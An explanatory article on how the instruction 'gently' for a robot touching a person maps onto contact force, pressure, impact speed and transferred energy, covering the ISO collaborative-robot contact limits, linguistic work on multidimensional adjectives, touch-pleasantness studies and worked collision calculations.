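# What "gentle" measures in robot contact: force, pressure, impact speed or energy

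## The four quantities a robot could keep low when told to be gentle

Engineers describe contact between a robot and a person with four quantities: the force of the push, the pressure on the skin, the speed at first touch and the energy that goes into the body. An instruction such as "put your hand gently on my shoulder" implies that at least one of these should be low but doesn't specify which. This ambiguity matters more for language-driven robots, whose motion comes wholly or partly from a model that takes instructions in ordinary language, than for robots whose programmers chose every number in advance. A language-driven system has to convert "gently" into a number at some stage between the instruction and the motor commands.

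Suppose four robots get the shoulder instruction, each with a limit on one quantity and none on the others.

A robot with a force limit never pushes harder than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of milk. That is a light touch from an open palm, but the limit also allows the full 10 newtons to press through a screw head sticking out of the palm. A robot with a pressure limit stays under 1 newton per square centimetre everywhere, so with a padded hand covering 100 square centimetres it can lean on a shoulder with almost 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack. A robot with a speed limit makes contact at 2 centimetres per second, but the limit doesn't restrict how hard it presses afterwards. A robot with an energy limit brings no more than a tenth of a joule of kinetic energy into the contact, so a light hand of 200 grams can still arrive at a metre per second, which is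 a brisk pat.

All four stay within their limits, and the owner of the shoulder could reasonably complain about any of them.

### The quantities and their everyday sizes

**Contact force** is the total push between the robot and the body or object, measured in newtons (N). A small apple resting on the hand presses with about 1 N.

**Contact pressure** is the contact force divided by the area it acts on, given here in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²). A blood-pressure cuff inflated to 120 millimetres of mercury presses on the arm at about 1.6 N/cm². In real contacts, pressure is uneven and rises at a knuckle or an edge, so engineers also look at peak pressure, the highest value anywhere in the contact.

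**Impact speed** is the speed of the robot relative to the body at first touch, in metres per second (m/s). Walking pace is about 1.4 m/s. The "reduced speed" setting of an industrial robot may not exceed 0.25 m/s, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an account by a member of the standards committees. Because impact speed is relative, a person who walks into a parked arm produces an impact speed of about 1.4 m/s even though the robot is not moving. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the safety limits for robot contact, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) raise the same difficulty with a person who runs into a stationary robot, and ask what the robot could have done to remain "safe".

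**Transferred energy** is the part of the kinetic energy (the energy of motion) that goes into deforming tissue or an object during contact. It is measured in joules (J). A small apple that falls one metre lands with about 1 J. The transferred part is often much smaller than the total, because a body part that is free to move is pushed along as well as compressed. Zanella and colleagues simulate a 3 kg robot mass hitting a 1 kg body part at 1 m/s. The robot has 1.5 J of kinetic energy, and only a quarter of it goes into compressing the tissue.

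Those masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that a robot or a body part presents along the direction of the collision. Effective mass differs from the weight on a scale because the joints let parts of the arm give way or stay behind. The same arm can therefore hit like a heavy object in one pose and a light one in another.

### Three contacts that pull the quantities apart

The four quantities are linked by formulas derived in a later section. In many ordinary contacts they rise and fall together, but they don't have to. The table gives rough estimates for three familiar contacts, assuming a needle tip with an area of 0.1 square millimetres, a 2 kg vice jaw, and a 15-gram foam ball that flattens by 3 centimetres on impact.

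| Contact | Peak force | Pressure | Impact speed | Kinetic energy at first touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle pressed lightly on a fingertip | 0.5 N | 500 N/cm² | 0.01 m/s | under 0.0001 J |
| Bench vice closing slowly on a hand | over 1,000 N | over 20 N/cm² | 0.001 m/s | 0.000001 J |
| Foam ball thrown at the chest | 30 N | 1 N/cm² | 8 m/s | 0.5 J |

The needle is the gentlest of the three by force, the foam ball by pressure, and the vice by speed or energy.

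The needle would press with only a twentieth of the shoulder robot's force limit, but it would still prick. It hurts because the contact area is tiny, and force, speed and energy don't take area into account. The foam ball arrives at 400 times the slow robot's speed limit, yet children throw such balls at each other for fun. Because the ball is soft, it stops over several centimetres and spreads its force over a patch as wide as a small saucer.

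The vice is the most awkward case for defining gentleness by energy. Its jaw has almost no kinetic energy when it touches the hand, but whoever keeps turning the handle then supplies the energy that crushes the hand. A robot's motors can also keep supplying energy after contact, and a limit on the energy at first touch doesn't cover any of it.

The foam ball and the vice also illustrate the distinction between transient and quasi-static contact, which robot safety standards rely on. In a transient contact, the body part can recoil or pull back from the moving robot. In a quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp the body part against something else, fixed or moving. These definitions are close to those the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gave in 2016, and the exact boundary between the two kinds of contact is disputed.

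### Collaborative robots and power and force limiting

Industry has already had to quantify contact because of collaborative robots, or cobots, which are designed to work alongside people without a cage. Zanella and colleagues describe cobots as usually having light structures, rounded edges and many sensors. Older industrial robots had none of these features and did not need them, since a fence kept everybody out while the machine was running. The fence also ruled out many jobs in which a person has to step in. Cobots were meant to make those jobs possible by combining the robot's endurance and precision with the person's skill at loosely defined tasks.

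The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, lists four techniques that ISO set out in 2016 for letting people and robots share a space. The robot can hold still under a monitored stop while a person is near. A person can guide it by hand. It can keep a minimum distance and slow down or stop as someone approaches. The fourth technique, power and force limiting, is the only one that allows contact between a moving robot and the people working around it.

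Power and force limiting permits planned or accidental contact as long as force and pressure stay under set limits for the body part touched. IBF Solutions notes that the force limit tends to be the deciding one for broad surfaces such as a padded arm, and the pressure limit for sharp-edged tools and workpieces. Zanella and colleagues describe how the scheme converts a tolerable force or pressure into a tolerable energy, and that energy into a maximum speed for the robot before contact. An engineer can set this speed in advance to protect the body from excessive force and pressure.

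### The documents that hold the limits

Two documents matter for the rest of the subject, and they contain the same numbers.

The older one is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually called ISO/TS 15066. It is a technical specification (TS), a step below a full standard. German accident insurers, whose umbrella body is the DGUV, had issued recommendations on workplaces with collaborative robots in 2009 to help companies with risk assessments, and ISO first published ISO 10218-2, its general standard for installing industrial robots, in 2011. But ISO/TS 15066 was the first document to define standardised safety requirements for human-robot collaboration, according to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, an interview with Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the committee. An annex to the 33-page specification sets out limits for quasi-static and transient contact. According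 to a note in the introduction, the values "are expected to evolve in future editions".

In February 2025 ISO published the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which absorbs most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The contact limits are now in its Annex M. Zanella and colleagues report that the limits are unchanged, so a designer can take them from either document. In both documents, the annex containing the limits is "informative", which in ISO's vocabulary means that it is guidance and not a requirement.

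The word "collaborative" now describes an application rather than a robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new ISO 10218-2, does not use the term "collaborative robot", and its introduction explains that engineers can develop, verify and validate only an application as collaborative. In Nelson Shea's account for Universal Robots, an application includes the tool on the end of the arm, the workpiece, the program and the intended use. Zanella and colleagues connect the change to the risk that people who believe a cobot is safe by design may skip the controls the job needs. The standard's introduction gives the examples of a small but harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, and a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. One arm could carry either, so nobody can certify an arm as gentle before knowing what it holds, how it moves, and whom it will touch and where.

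Wiley Industry News (2025) reported that the United States had adopted the new text as the national standard R15.06-2025, with the same switch from "robot" to "application". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the text to the EU list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. Authorities there now presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal safety requirements that the standard covers. The list lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the Machinery Directive to which it belongs.

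### Who the limits are for

None of this was written for a robot touching someone at home. ISO 10218-2 covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people present are "working adults". ISO excludes medical uses, healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, service robots accessible to the public, household consumer products, and lifting or carrying people. A robot that helps a patient out of bed is therefore outside the scope for at least two reasons.

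ISO/TS 15066 is similarly narrow. ISO states that it does not apply to non-industrial robots, "although the safety principles presented can be ...". Designers of home and care robots who use its numbers are therefore applying them outside their intended scope. That may be sensible, since limits for healthy adults are better than none, but the designers have to argue that the numbers suit a child or a ninety-year-old with thin skin.

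A separate standard, ISO 13482, does cover robots for personal use. Its second edition, titled ISO's *Robotics*, was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. Its safety requirements for service robots take account of physical contact with people. To check whether a given contact stays within limits, ISO's *Robotics* (2023), numbered ISO/PAS 5672, specifies how to measure force and pressure in contacts between people and robots. It applies to industrial or service settings, but again for professional use.

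### Whether a successor is on the way

A successor to ISO/TS 15066 is in preparation and will be numbered ISO 15066-1. *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the project as begun on 23 June 2025, with the 2016 specification as its previous edition. Its subject is "biomechanical thresholds and data", so the limits themselves are up for revision. An ISO work list from June 2026 had the project at stage 20.00, meaning it was registered but had no committee draft yet. DIN's *Robotics* shows that by the autumn the title had changed to "Physical contact with robots". The 2016 text remains in force, and in November 2026 the British robotics committee's page, BSI's *AMT/10*, still listed it as a published document.

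A different ISO committee, responsible for machinery in general, has drafted a report called *Safety of machinery* (2025), which covers contact below the neck between people and moving machine parts of any kind. For brief impacts, the draft limits energy as well as force and pressure, whereas ISO/TS 15066 starts with force and pressure and derives energy from them. The draft went to a vote in July 2025 and back to the committee in February 2026.

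## What people mean by "gentle"

The standards set numerical limits, but a person who wants a robot to touch a shoulder gently usually has no number in mind. Linguists and philosophers have worked out in some detail how words like "gently" get their meaning. Most of that work concerns adjectives, but it also applies to "gently", since to touch someone gently is to give them a gentle touch.

### A standard that moves with the context

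"Gentle" is a gradable adjective, which means that one touch can be gentler than another. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, analyse such adjectives as measurements. "Expensive" places each thing on a scale of cost, and the thing counts as expensive if its cost exceeds a standard. The standard depends on a comparison class, which is the set of similar things the speaker has in mind. Their example is NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission but expensive compared with the mountain bikes and sport utility vehicles that share its name.

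Touch works the same way. A physiotherapist gently bending a stiff knee may push with far more force than someone gently removing an eyelash from a cheek. Even if everyone agreed that "gentle" referred to force, a robot couldn't get a number from the word alone. It would also need to know whether the person meant gentle for a massage or gentle for washing a face.

Kennedy and McNally also distinguish scales that have end points from scales that don't. "Empty" needs no comparison class, because a glass is empty when there is nothing in it. Contact force has an end point at zero newtons, but a gentle touch can only approach it, because at zero force there is no touch. A robot that never reaches the shoulder stays within any limit, but it hasn't followed the instruction. Speakers therefore rely on context to set the standard for "gentle", as they do for "tall".

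### Several scales in one word

Some adjectives involve more than one scale. In *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives*, the linguist Sassoon (2013) contrasts "long" with "healthy". "Long" can refer to time or space, but speakers never mean both at once, so she doesn't count it as truly multidimensional. "Healthy" has many respects that can matter together, and it makes sense to ask "healthy in what respect?" The same question makes sense for a touch that someone calls gentle, since it may be gentle in its force but not in its speed.

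In *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, Sassoon argues that the way respects combine into one verdict differs between opposites. A person has to be healthy in every respect that counts to be healthy, but one illness is enough to make them sick. "Clean" and "safe" work like "healthy", while "dirty" and "dangerous" work like "sick".

Sassoon's evidence comes from phrases with "except", which fit claims about all of something. "Everyone is happy except for Dan" is fine, but "someone is happy except for Dan" is not. By the same logic, "healthy except for high blood pressure" should sound natural and "sick except for normal blood pressure" should sound wrong. Sassoon had 25 people rate each of several hundred short texts for naturalness, covering 18 pairs of opposites. She then scored each adjective by how much more natural an exception sounded when the adjective was asserted than when it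 was negated, correcting for the general awkwardness of negation. A positive score suggests that the adjective must hold in every respect, and a negative score suggests that one respect is enough. "Clean" scored 4.27 and "dirty" minus 3.32, while "safe" scored 1.11 and "dangerous" minus 2.73. The pattern doesn't always hold, since "excellent" scored minus 1.38.

"Gentle" and "rough" were not on her list, but readers can test them the same way. "The nurse was gentle except when she pulled off the plaster" sounds fine, but "The nurse was rough except for her slow movements" sounds odd. By this test, "gentle" belongs with "clean" and "safe", and contact that is bad in one respect is not gentle. This fits the example of the needle on the fingertip, which fails to be gentle only because of its pressure.

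### "Gentle but firm"

A contact can be gentle without being low in every measure. People describe handshakes, massages and the way a good vet holds a dog as "gentle but firm" without contradiction, even though firmness takes a fair amount of force. They don't hear the firmness as a lapse in gentleness. "The handshake was gentle except that it was firm" sounds strange because "except" would mark the firmness as a failure.

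A "gentle but quick" dab with cotton wool is easy to imagine, but a "gentle but jerky" push is much harder to imagine. These are intuitions, and a survey like Sassoon's could overturn them, but they count against the strictest reading of "gentle", which requires force, pressure, speed and energy to all be low every time.

Alternatively, "gentle" could depend on an overall balance, with a high value on one scale offset by low values on the others. Sassoon would probably reject this for an adjective. In *Adjectival vs. Nominal Categorization Processes* (2011), she proposes that nouns work by averaging, so an animal counts as a bird if it scores well enough overall on being small, feathered, winged and so on. Adjectives, on her account, combine their respects with "and" or "or".

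The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) leave more room for trade-offs in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. They describe the verdict as the output of an aggregation function, a rule that combines several rankings into one. Context may rule out some functions but leave several, which makes even the comparison "gentler than" vague. For example, one robot hand might arrive at 20 centimetres per second and push with 5 N, while another arrives at 2 centimetres per second and pushes with 15 N. The second hand is gentler under a rule that gives most weight to speed, but the first is gentler under one that gives most weight to force, and the meaning of "gentle" in English doesn't determine which rule to use. A third hand that was slower than both and pushed less would be the gentlest under any sensible rule based only on speed and force.

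D'Ambrosio and Hedden also borrow a result from voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if voters supply only rankings, with no way to compare how strongly each voter feels, no rule for combining the rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that there be no dictator, a voter whose preferences always prevail. If dimensions take the place of voters, defining gentleness as low force alone makes force the dictator. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that Arrow's result applies to most adjectives, because people use them without trouble. If it doesn't apply, at least one of his conditions must fail.

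Physical quantities help because they are measured in units, not just ranked. But force and speed have different units, so somebody still has to decide how much of one offsets how much of the other. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) argues that a less restrictive view of measurement makes it possible to combine even dimensions that have different types of scale. The word "gentle" doesn't specify how to weigh force against speed, though, and the later comparison of definitions covers that choice.

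"Gentle but firm" also has a simpler explanation. According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, the linguist Christopher Kennedy has suggested that "large", said of a city, refers to either population or area, but not both at once. They disagree with him about "large", but if "gentle" worked that way, a gentle but firm handshake would have a slow approach and a strong grip, and calling it gentle wouldn't require balancing the two.

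### Soft, light, slow and careful

Most words close in meaning to "gentle" are easier to define. A light touch has little force, and a slow touch has little speed. Neither property is enough to make a touch gentle, since a needle can pierce skin with little force and a vice can crush a finger slowly.

"Soft" mainly describes materials. *The Impact of Task Context on Pleasantness and Softness Estimations* treats softness as a property of the thing touched, and one of the main properties people detect with their fingers. A soft robot hand spreads its push over more skin, which lowers the pressure, but its motor can still push hard. "Softly" describes the way of touching, so "touch it softly" means much the same as "touch it gently", whatever the hand is made of.

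"Careful" describes the attention someone pays. Care often leads to gentle contact because people who pay attention notice when they are about to hurt someone, but careful actions aren't always gentle. A dentist drills carefully, and movers can carefully haul a piano up a staircase using hundreds of newtons of force.

"Gentle" can also mean gradual, which force, pressure, impact speed and energy don't capture. A gentle slope rises gradually, and a driver who brakes gently slows down gradually. Two hands can press on a shoulder with the same final force of 10 N, one reaching it over two seconds and the other in a twentieth of a second. Most people would call only the first one gentle, though peak force and peak pressure may be identical. Suddenness may therefore be a fifth dimension, and an engineer who limits only the usual four may miss it.

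### Manner, effect and attitude

So far "gentle" has described a way of moving. It can also describe an effect, as with a soap that doesn't irritate the skin, or an attitude, as with a person who wouldn't wish to hurt anybody.

"Gentle" can describe a person's attitude, the manner of their touch or its effect, and a touch is often gentle in one sense but not another. "She was gentle, but it still hurt" can accurately describe a dressing change in which the nurse moved gently but the burn was sore. A kind but clumsy uncle has a gentle attitude but not a gentle touch. A pickpocket touches the victim so lightly that they feel almost nothing, but does so to steal from them, not out of kindness.

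"Gentle" refers directly to physical quantities only when it describes the manner of a touch. The effect of a touch depends on those quantities and on the body being touched, so a hand that is gentle on one shoulder is not gentle on a sunburnt one. A gentle attitude is not a physical quantity, though it affects how a touch comes across. *Surrogate bias*, an experiment in which people see their own avatar touched by virtual agents, starts from earlier findings that the meaning of a touch depends on who the two parties are as well as on its mechanics.

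A person who tells a robot to be gentle may care mostly about the effect ("don't hurt me") or even the attitude ("treat me with some respect"), but a controller can act only on the manner of the movement. Someone therefore has to work out which movement will produce the wanted effect.

### Turning words into pushes and pushes into words

People can usually demonstrate a gentle push even if they couldn't put a number on it. *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from physical therapy. A therapist tells a patient that she will lift the leg gently. The patient doesn't know how gentle it will be, or whether it will hurt, until the therapist starts to push.

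In a study of how such words match forces, ten people aged 21 to 32 worked with an industrial robot arm that had a force sensor near its tip. In one task, each person read 42 short phrases, such as "smoothly right" or "backward quickly", and moved the arm in a way that seemed to fit. In the other, each person held the arm while it made random movements and described each one afterwards. The robot's forces ranged from 0.5 to 15 N, and its movements lasted one to four seconds. Participants built their descriptions from 18 direction words and 12 modifiers, including "softly", "lightly", "slowly", "gradually" and "harshly".

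Each trial gave a force profile, a record of the push's force in each of three directions over time. The size, direction and duration of the force varied with the words. For example, "softly forward" and "greatly forward" produced pushes in the same direction but with different strengths.

Tejwani and colleagues then trained a neural network to compress both phrases and force profiles into lists of 16 numbers, so that a phrase and a push that belong together get similar lists. The network can then translate either way, and did so 20 to 30 per cent better than simpler methods. To grade its translations from force into words, they measured how close its words were in meaning to the participants' own, with 1 as a perfect match. The best version scored 0.78 for whole phrases but only 0.58 for the modifiers. The phrase score is the average of the modifier and direction scores, so the direction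 score must have been about 0.98. The network was almost perfect at describing which way a push went, but much less accurate at describing how it was made, which is the part that matters for "gently".

A cruder method in the same study reduced each push to its total impulse, which is force multiplied by time, so a push of 1 N for four seconds counted the same as a push of 4 N for one second. This method was substantially worse at reproducing the participants' forces. That may be because people care how force is spread over time, but the method was also simpler in other ways, which could also explain the result.

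People differ in strength, so Tejwani and colleagues rescaled the forces to show their pattern rather than their absolute size. As a result, the study doesn't give a value in newtons for "softly". The researchers note that the same phrase, such as "gently left", could correspond to very different forces from different users.

"Gently" was not among the 12 modifiers either. When someone types a phrase from outside the vocabulary, the system uses a language model trained on text to find the listed phrase with the most similar meaning. A request to move "gently left" might therefore be treated as "softly left". The resulting force would then depend on what ten people did for "softly" and on how closely the language model matches the two words.

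The participants were also moving a robot arm by its end, not touching anyone. The sensor didn't record contact area either, so the results provide no evidence about pressure.

### Is slower always better?

In studies of stroking, researchers stroke people's skin at a known force and speed, then ask them how the touch feels.

*Coding of pleasant touch by unmyelinated afferents in humans* (2009) reports that people found strokes with a soft brush most pleasant at speeds of 1 to 10 centimetres per second. The same speeds produced the strongest response in C-tactile fibres, slow-conducting nerve fibres in hairy skin that many researchers link to the pleasure of a caress.

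In *Hold me or stroke me?*, Ali, Makdani and colleagues (2023) also varied force. A machine drew a foam pad of about 10 by 2 centimetres along the forearms of 31 volunteers, using three forces (0.05, 0.4 and 1.5 N) and five speeds from 0.3 to 30 centimetres per second. In a sixth condition, the pad rested on the arm for three seconds. The volunteers rated each touch from minus 10 (unpleasant) to plus 10 (pleasant).

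The volunteers liked stroking at 10 centimetres per second best. They liked the slowest stroke, at 0.3 centimetres per second, less than either a still pad or a stroke at 30 centimetres per second. They also preferred a force of 0.4 N to both 0.05 N and 1.5 N, so slower or lighter contact isn't always better. When the pad was still, Ali and colleagues detected no effect of force.

All these forces are small. Even 1.5 N, spread over the whole pad, comes to less than 0.1 N/cm², around a twentieth of the pressure under a blood-pressure cuff. People evidently have preferences about touch that is far too light to hurt. A robot could stay within generous force and pressure limits and still stroke its owner in a way they dislike.

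Stroking speed is the speed of movement along the skin, whereas the important part of impact speed is directed into the body. So a preference for stroking at 10 centimetres per second doesn't mean that people like a hand to land on them at that speed.

Pleasantness is also different from gentleness, and none of these volunteers rated how gentle a stroke was. But researchers' own use of the word is some evidence of what it means. *Pleasantness Only?* (Sailer, Hausmann and Croy, 2020) describes as gentle any stroking from 0.1 to 30 centimetres per second, a 300-fold range, and then discusses which of those speeds people find pleasant. In the paper's own experiment, the force was 0.4 N at every speed. This looks like the manner use of "gentle", depending mostly on low force, at least in a laboratory where nothing sharp or sudden happens.

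Their experiment also shows that ratings depend on the wording of the question. Forty-three people rated brush strokes on seven scales with German labels. Pleasantness peaked at the middle speeds, and roughness did too, which surprised the researchers. Ratings from hard to soft and from weak to intense showed no such peak. An engineer who wanted a proxy for "gentle" would get a different best speed depending on whether people were asked to rate how "pleasant", "soft" or "smooth" the strokes felt.

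A strong response from C-tactile nerve fibres doesn't show that a touch is gentle. *Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations* notes that these fibres respond equally well to a pinprick and to a smooth probe, so other fibres have to distinguish the two.

The preference for middle speeds is also an average across people. When Sailer and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's pleasantness ratings, only 10 of the 43 showed a clear relation to speed. Five of them preferred faster strokes, three preferred slower ones, and two showed the rise and fall that appears in the group average. With three strokes per speed, the individual ratings are noisy, and more trials might reveal more patterns. Still, these results give little assurance that a robot stroking everyone at the group's favourite speed would please any particular person. Someone who liked that speed might also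 stop liking it. *Rapid and Unpredictable Shifts in Perceived Pleasantness of Continuous Affective Touch* describes an earlier experiment in which people had their forearms brushed for 50 minutes. At 3 centimetres per second, a speed that people usually enjoy, the strokes became less pleasant over time.

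## How speed, energy, force and pressure are linked in one collision

When a robot's hand lands on a shoulder, its speed at impact helps determine the energy, force and pressure of the collision. ISO/TS 15066 links these four quantities through a simple model in which a spring, representing soft tissue, connects the mass of the robot to the mass of the body part. An engineer who knows the two masses, the spring's stiffness and the contact area can use any one of the quantities to calculate the other three.

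### From impact speed to pressure

Zanella and colleagues give the full derivation. A robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a stationary body part with effective mass m_H. On contact the spring starts to compress, which slows the robot and pushes the body part forward. The spring keeps shortening while the robot is faster than the body part, so it is shortest when both move at the same speed.

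Momentum, which is mass times velocity, gives this common speed, v_c. No outside force acts in the model, so the total momentum stays the same:

m_R·v = (m_R + m_H)·v_c, so v_c = m_R·v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy, however, has fallen. The spring has stored the difference, which is the transferred energy U:

U = ½·m_R·v² − ½·(m_R + m_H)·v_c² = ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It is smaller than the lighter of the two masses but never less than half of it, so it depends mostly on the lighter mass. The share of the robot's kinetic energy that ends up in the spring is m_H / (m_R + m_H). For the 3 kg robot and 1 kg body part mentioned earlier, this share is a quarter.

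A spring of stiffness k that has shortened by a distance x pushes back with a force F = k·x. It stores ½·k·x², which is the same as F²/(2k). Setting this equal to ½·μ·v² gives the peak force:

F = v·√(μ·k)

Dividing by the contact area A gives the mean pressure, p = F/A. The model can't predict the peak pressure.

Force and pressure are proportional to impact speed, while energy is proportional to its square. Doubling the robot's impact speed doubles the force and pressure and quadruples the energy transferred.

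### From a limit back to a speed

A safety engineer usually needs the calculation in reverse, because the standard limits force and pressure but the robot's program sets its speed. For a force limit F_max, the highest allowed speed is

v_max = F_max / √(μ·k)

For a pressure limit, F_max is the permitted pressure times the contact area, so doubling the area doubles the allowed speed. The most energy the tissue may store is U_max = F_max²/(2k), so the same speed limit can be written as √(2·U_max/μ).

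Zanella and colleagues make two errors in presenting their speed formula. The last form of the equation has U where √(2U) belongs, and their commentary describes the speed as inversely dependent on k. The speed is instead proportional to 1/√k, so tissue that is four times as stiff halves the allowed speed rather than quartering it.

### One robot, a hand and a back

A small robot might, for example, have an effective mass of 4 kg and move at 0.25 m/s. KANBrief (2023), a German newsletter on safety standards, reported that the revision of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots themselves, has a lower class for robots with a total mass up to 10 kg, force up to 50 N and speed up to 0.25 m/s.

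Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) give the specification's figures for body parts in *ISO/TS 15066*, a study of how differently people can read the specification. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, and a back has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 35 N/mm. The formulas need stiffness in newtons per metre, so the stiffness values become 75,000 and 35,000 N/m.

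For a hand that is free to move, μ is 4 × 0.6 / 4.6, or 0.52 kg. The transferred energy is ½ × 0.52 × 0.25², about 0.016 J, and the peak force is 0.25 × √(0.52 × 75,000), about 49 N. The tissue compresses by 0.7 millimetres, and the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after first touch.

For the back, μ is 3.6 kg and the transferred energy is 0.11 J. The tissue compresses by 2.5 millimetres, and the force peaks at 89 N after 16 milliseconds.

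At the same impact speed, the force on the back is nearly twice the force on the hand, and the tissue absorbs seven times as much energy. The light hand accelerates to 0.22 m/s and the robot hardly slows down, so only 13 per cent of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the hand's tissue. The back barely moves, so its tissue absorbs 91 per cent.

The table shows what happens at the same speed of 0.25 m/s with lighter and heavier robots, and with two contact areas.

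| Robot's effective mass | Body part | Transferred energy | Peak force | Mean pressure over 1 cm² | Mean pressure over 10 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | Hand | 0.012 J | 42 N | 42 N/cm² | 4.2 N/cm² |
| 4 kg | Hand | 0.016 J | 49 N | 49 N/cm² | 4.9 N/cm² |
| 8 kg | Hand | 0.017 J | 51 N | 51 N/cm² | 5.1 N/cm² |
| 1 kg | Back | 0.030 J | 46 N | 46 N/cm² | 4.6 N/cm² |
| 4 kg | Back | 0.11 J | 89 N | 89 N/cm² | 8.9 N/cm² |
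| 8 kg | Back | 0.21 J | 121 N | 121 N/cm² | 12 N/cm² |

Doubling the robot's mass from 4 to 8 kg raises the force on the hand by only 3 per cent, because the hand is much lighter than either robot. It raises the force on the back by 35 per cent. In this model, a larger contact area lowers the pressure and changes nothing else. In a real contact, a wider surface also compresses more tissue, which changes the stiffness a little.

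Suppose the robot's owner likes how it touches her hand and asks for an equally gentle touch on her back. If "equally gentle" means equal speed, the 4 kg robot should again arrive at 0.25 m/s. For equal force it should arrive at 0.14 m/s, and for equal energy at just over 0.09 m/s. If the flatter back doubles the contact area, equal pressure allows 0.28 m/s, which is faster than the robot's approach to her hand.

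When the masses, stiffness and contact area are fixed, speed, energy, force and pressure rise and fall together, so it hardly matters which one is limited. For the 4 kg robot touching a free hand over 1 cm², limits of 0.25 m/s, 0.016 J, 49 N and 49 N/cm² are equivalent. The choice does matter when the limit has to cover different bodies, tools and postures.

### Why the rebound makes no difference to the peak

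ISO's derivation treats the collision as fully inelastic, meaning that the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, object that most real collisions fall between fully inelastic and fully elastic. They conclude that the speed limit is often stricter than it needs to be.

Zanella and colleagues disagree, because the load on the tissue peaks when the spring is shortest, before any rebound. The peak is therefore the same whether the spring then returns its energy or turns it into heat. ISO arrives at the same formula because two bodies that stick together end up moving at v_c, which is also their speed at greatest compression.

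This settles the objection for the rebound, but real materials also lose energy while they are being compressed. Wang, Dehio and Kheddar (2021), in *On Inverse Inertia Matrix and Contact-Force Model for Robotic Manipulators*, had a Panda robot arm strike a force sensor on a rigid wall 150 times, in three postures and at 0.08 to 0.18 m/s. A pure spring did not fit their measurements, because its force and compression would peak at the same moment, and the measured force peaked first. The model that fitted had a spring and, alongside it, a damper, which resists harder the faster it moves.

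Damping removes energy that would otherwise compress the spring, but the damper also exerts a force of its own. A moderate amount of damping lowers the peak force, and a large amount raises it. Wang and colleagues used a hard tip on a hard wall, so their results don't show how much damping flesh provides.

*Predicting the Post-Impact Velocity of a Robotic Arm via Rigid Multibody Models* (2020) includes a more detailed model, in which damping increases with contact depth so that the force starts from zero. The model also treats the robot as two masses joined by a flexible coupling, because a real arm bends at its joints.

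### Flesh and padding as springs

Using a single stiffness for each body part is also a simplification, because flesh tends to stiffen as it compresses. According to a DGUV summary, researchers at Fraunhofer IFF and the IFA, the German accident insurers' institute, used data from more than 100 people to describe each body part with a curve made of several straight segments.

Stiffness values and force limits have to match. The DGUV report on the study warns that testing cobots with new limits and the old stiffness values would give incorrect results. The formula for v_max includes both F_max and k, so an engineer who raises F_max but leaves k too low will let the robot move too fast.

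The same problem affects measuring devices, which contain springs. Peak force is proportional to √k, so a device with a 75 N/mm spring would read about 46 per cent more than the force on a back with a stiffness of 35 N/mm. The IFA has published a table for such conversions, according to the DGUV.

Engineers can also add a spring by padding the robot. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of air-filled pads with an approximate stiffness of 3 N/mm and 16 mm of room to compress. If the 4 kg robot had such a pad and it behaved as an ideal spring, the peak force would fall from 49 N to about 10 N on the hand and from 89 N to about 25 N on the back. The pad and the person together would still have to store ½·μ·v², but the pad would take more than nine tenths of it. A limit on the robot's speed or kinetic energy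 would not reflect this reduction in force.

Measured improvements were smaller. In collisions with a movable target at 0.2 to 0.7 m/s, pads that only cushioned the impact reduced the peak force by about 40 per cent on a Universal Robots UR10e and 46 per cent on a KUKA iiwa. The difference is partly because a pad flattens completely in a faster collision and then can't absorb any more energy. Svarny and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the energy of a fully flattened pad, about 0.38 J, from the energy that the body has to absorb. Their formula predicted the forces better than the original when the robot had a pad.

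### Motors that push during the contact

The derivation assumes no outside force, but a robot's motors may keep pushing until the controller detects the contact and reacts.

If the robot's motors keep pushing with a steady force P during the collision, the peak force rises from F₀ to a + √(a² + F₀²), where a = P·m_H / (m_R + m_H). For the 4 kg robot and a 50 N push, the peak rises from 49 N to 56 N on the free hand and from 89 N to 146 N on the back. The hand accelerates along with the robot, so little of the push passes through its tissue, whereas the heavy back resists nearly all of it. If a body part has no room to move, a equals the full push P.

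Svarny and colleagues estimated each arm's mass by adding up the force over time until it peaked, then dividing by the impact speed. The result would equal the arm's effective mass if only the arm's momentum pushed on the sensor. For the UR10e, slow collisions with a fixed sensor gave as much as 60 kg, compared with 12.5 kg from a model of the arm. They suspect that the controller and the robot's motion account for the gap.

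Controllers can also reduce the force if the collision lasts long enough for them to react. When the target could move, a pad that triggered a stop lowered the peak force no more than one that only cushioned the impact, presumably because the collision was over too quickly. Against a fixed target, a pad that triggered the UR10e's strictest stop lowered the peak force by 56 per cent on average, compared with no pad.

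### How heavy is a robot arm?

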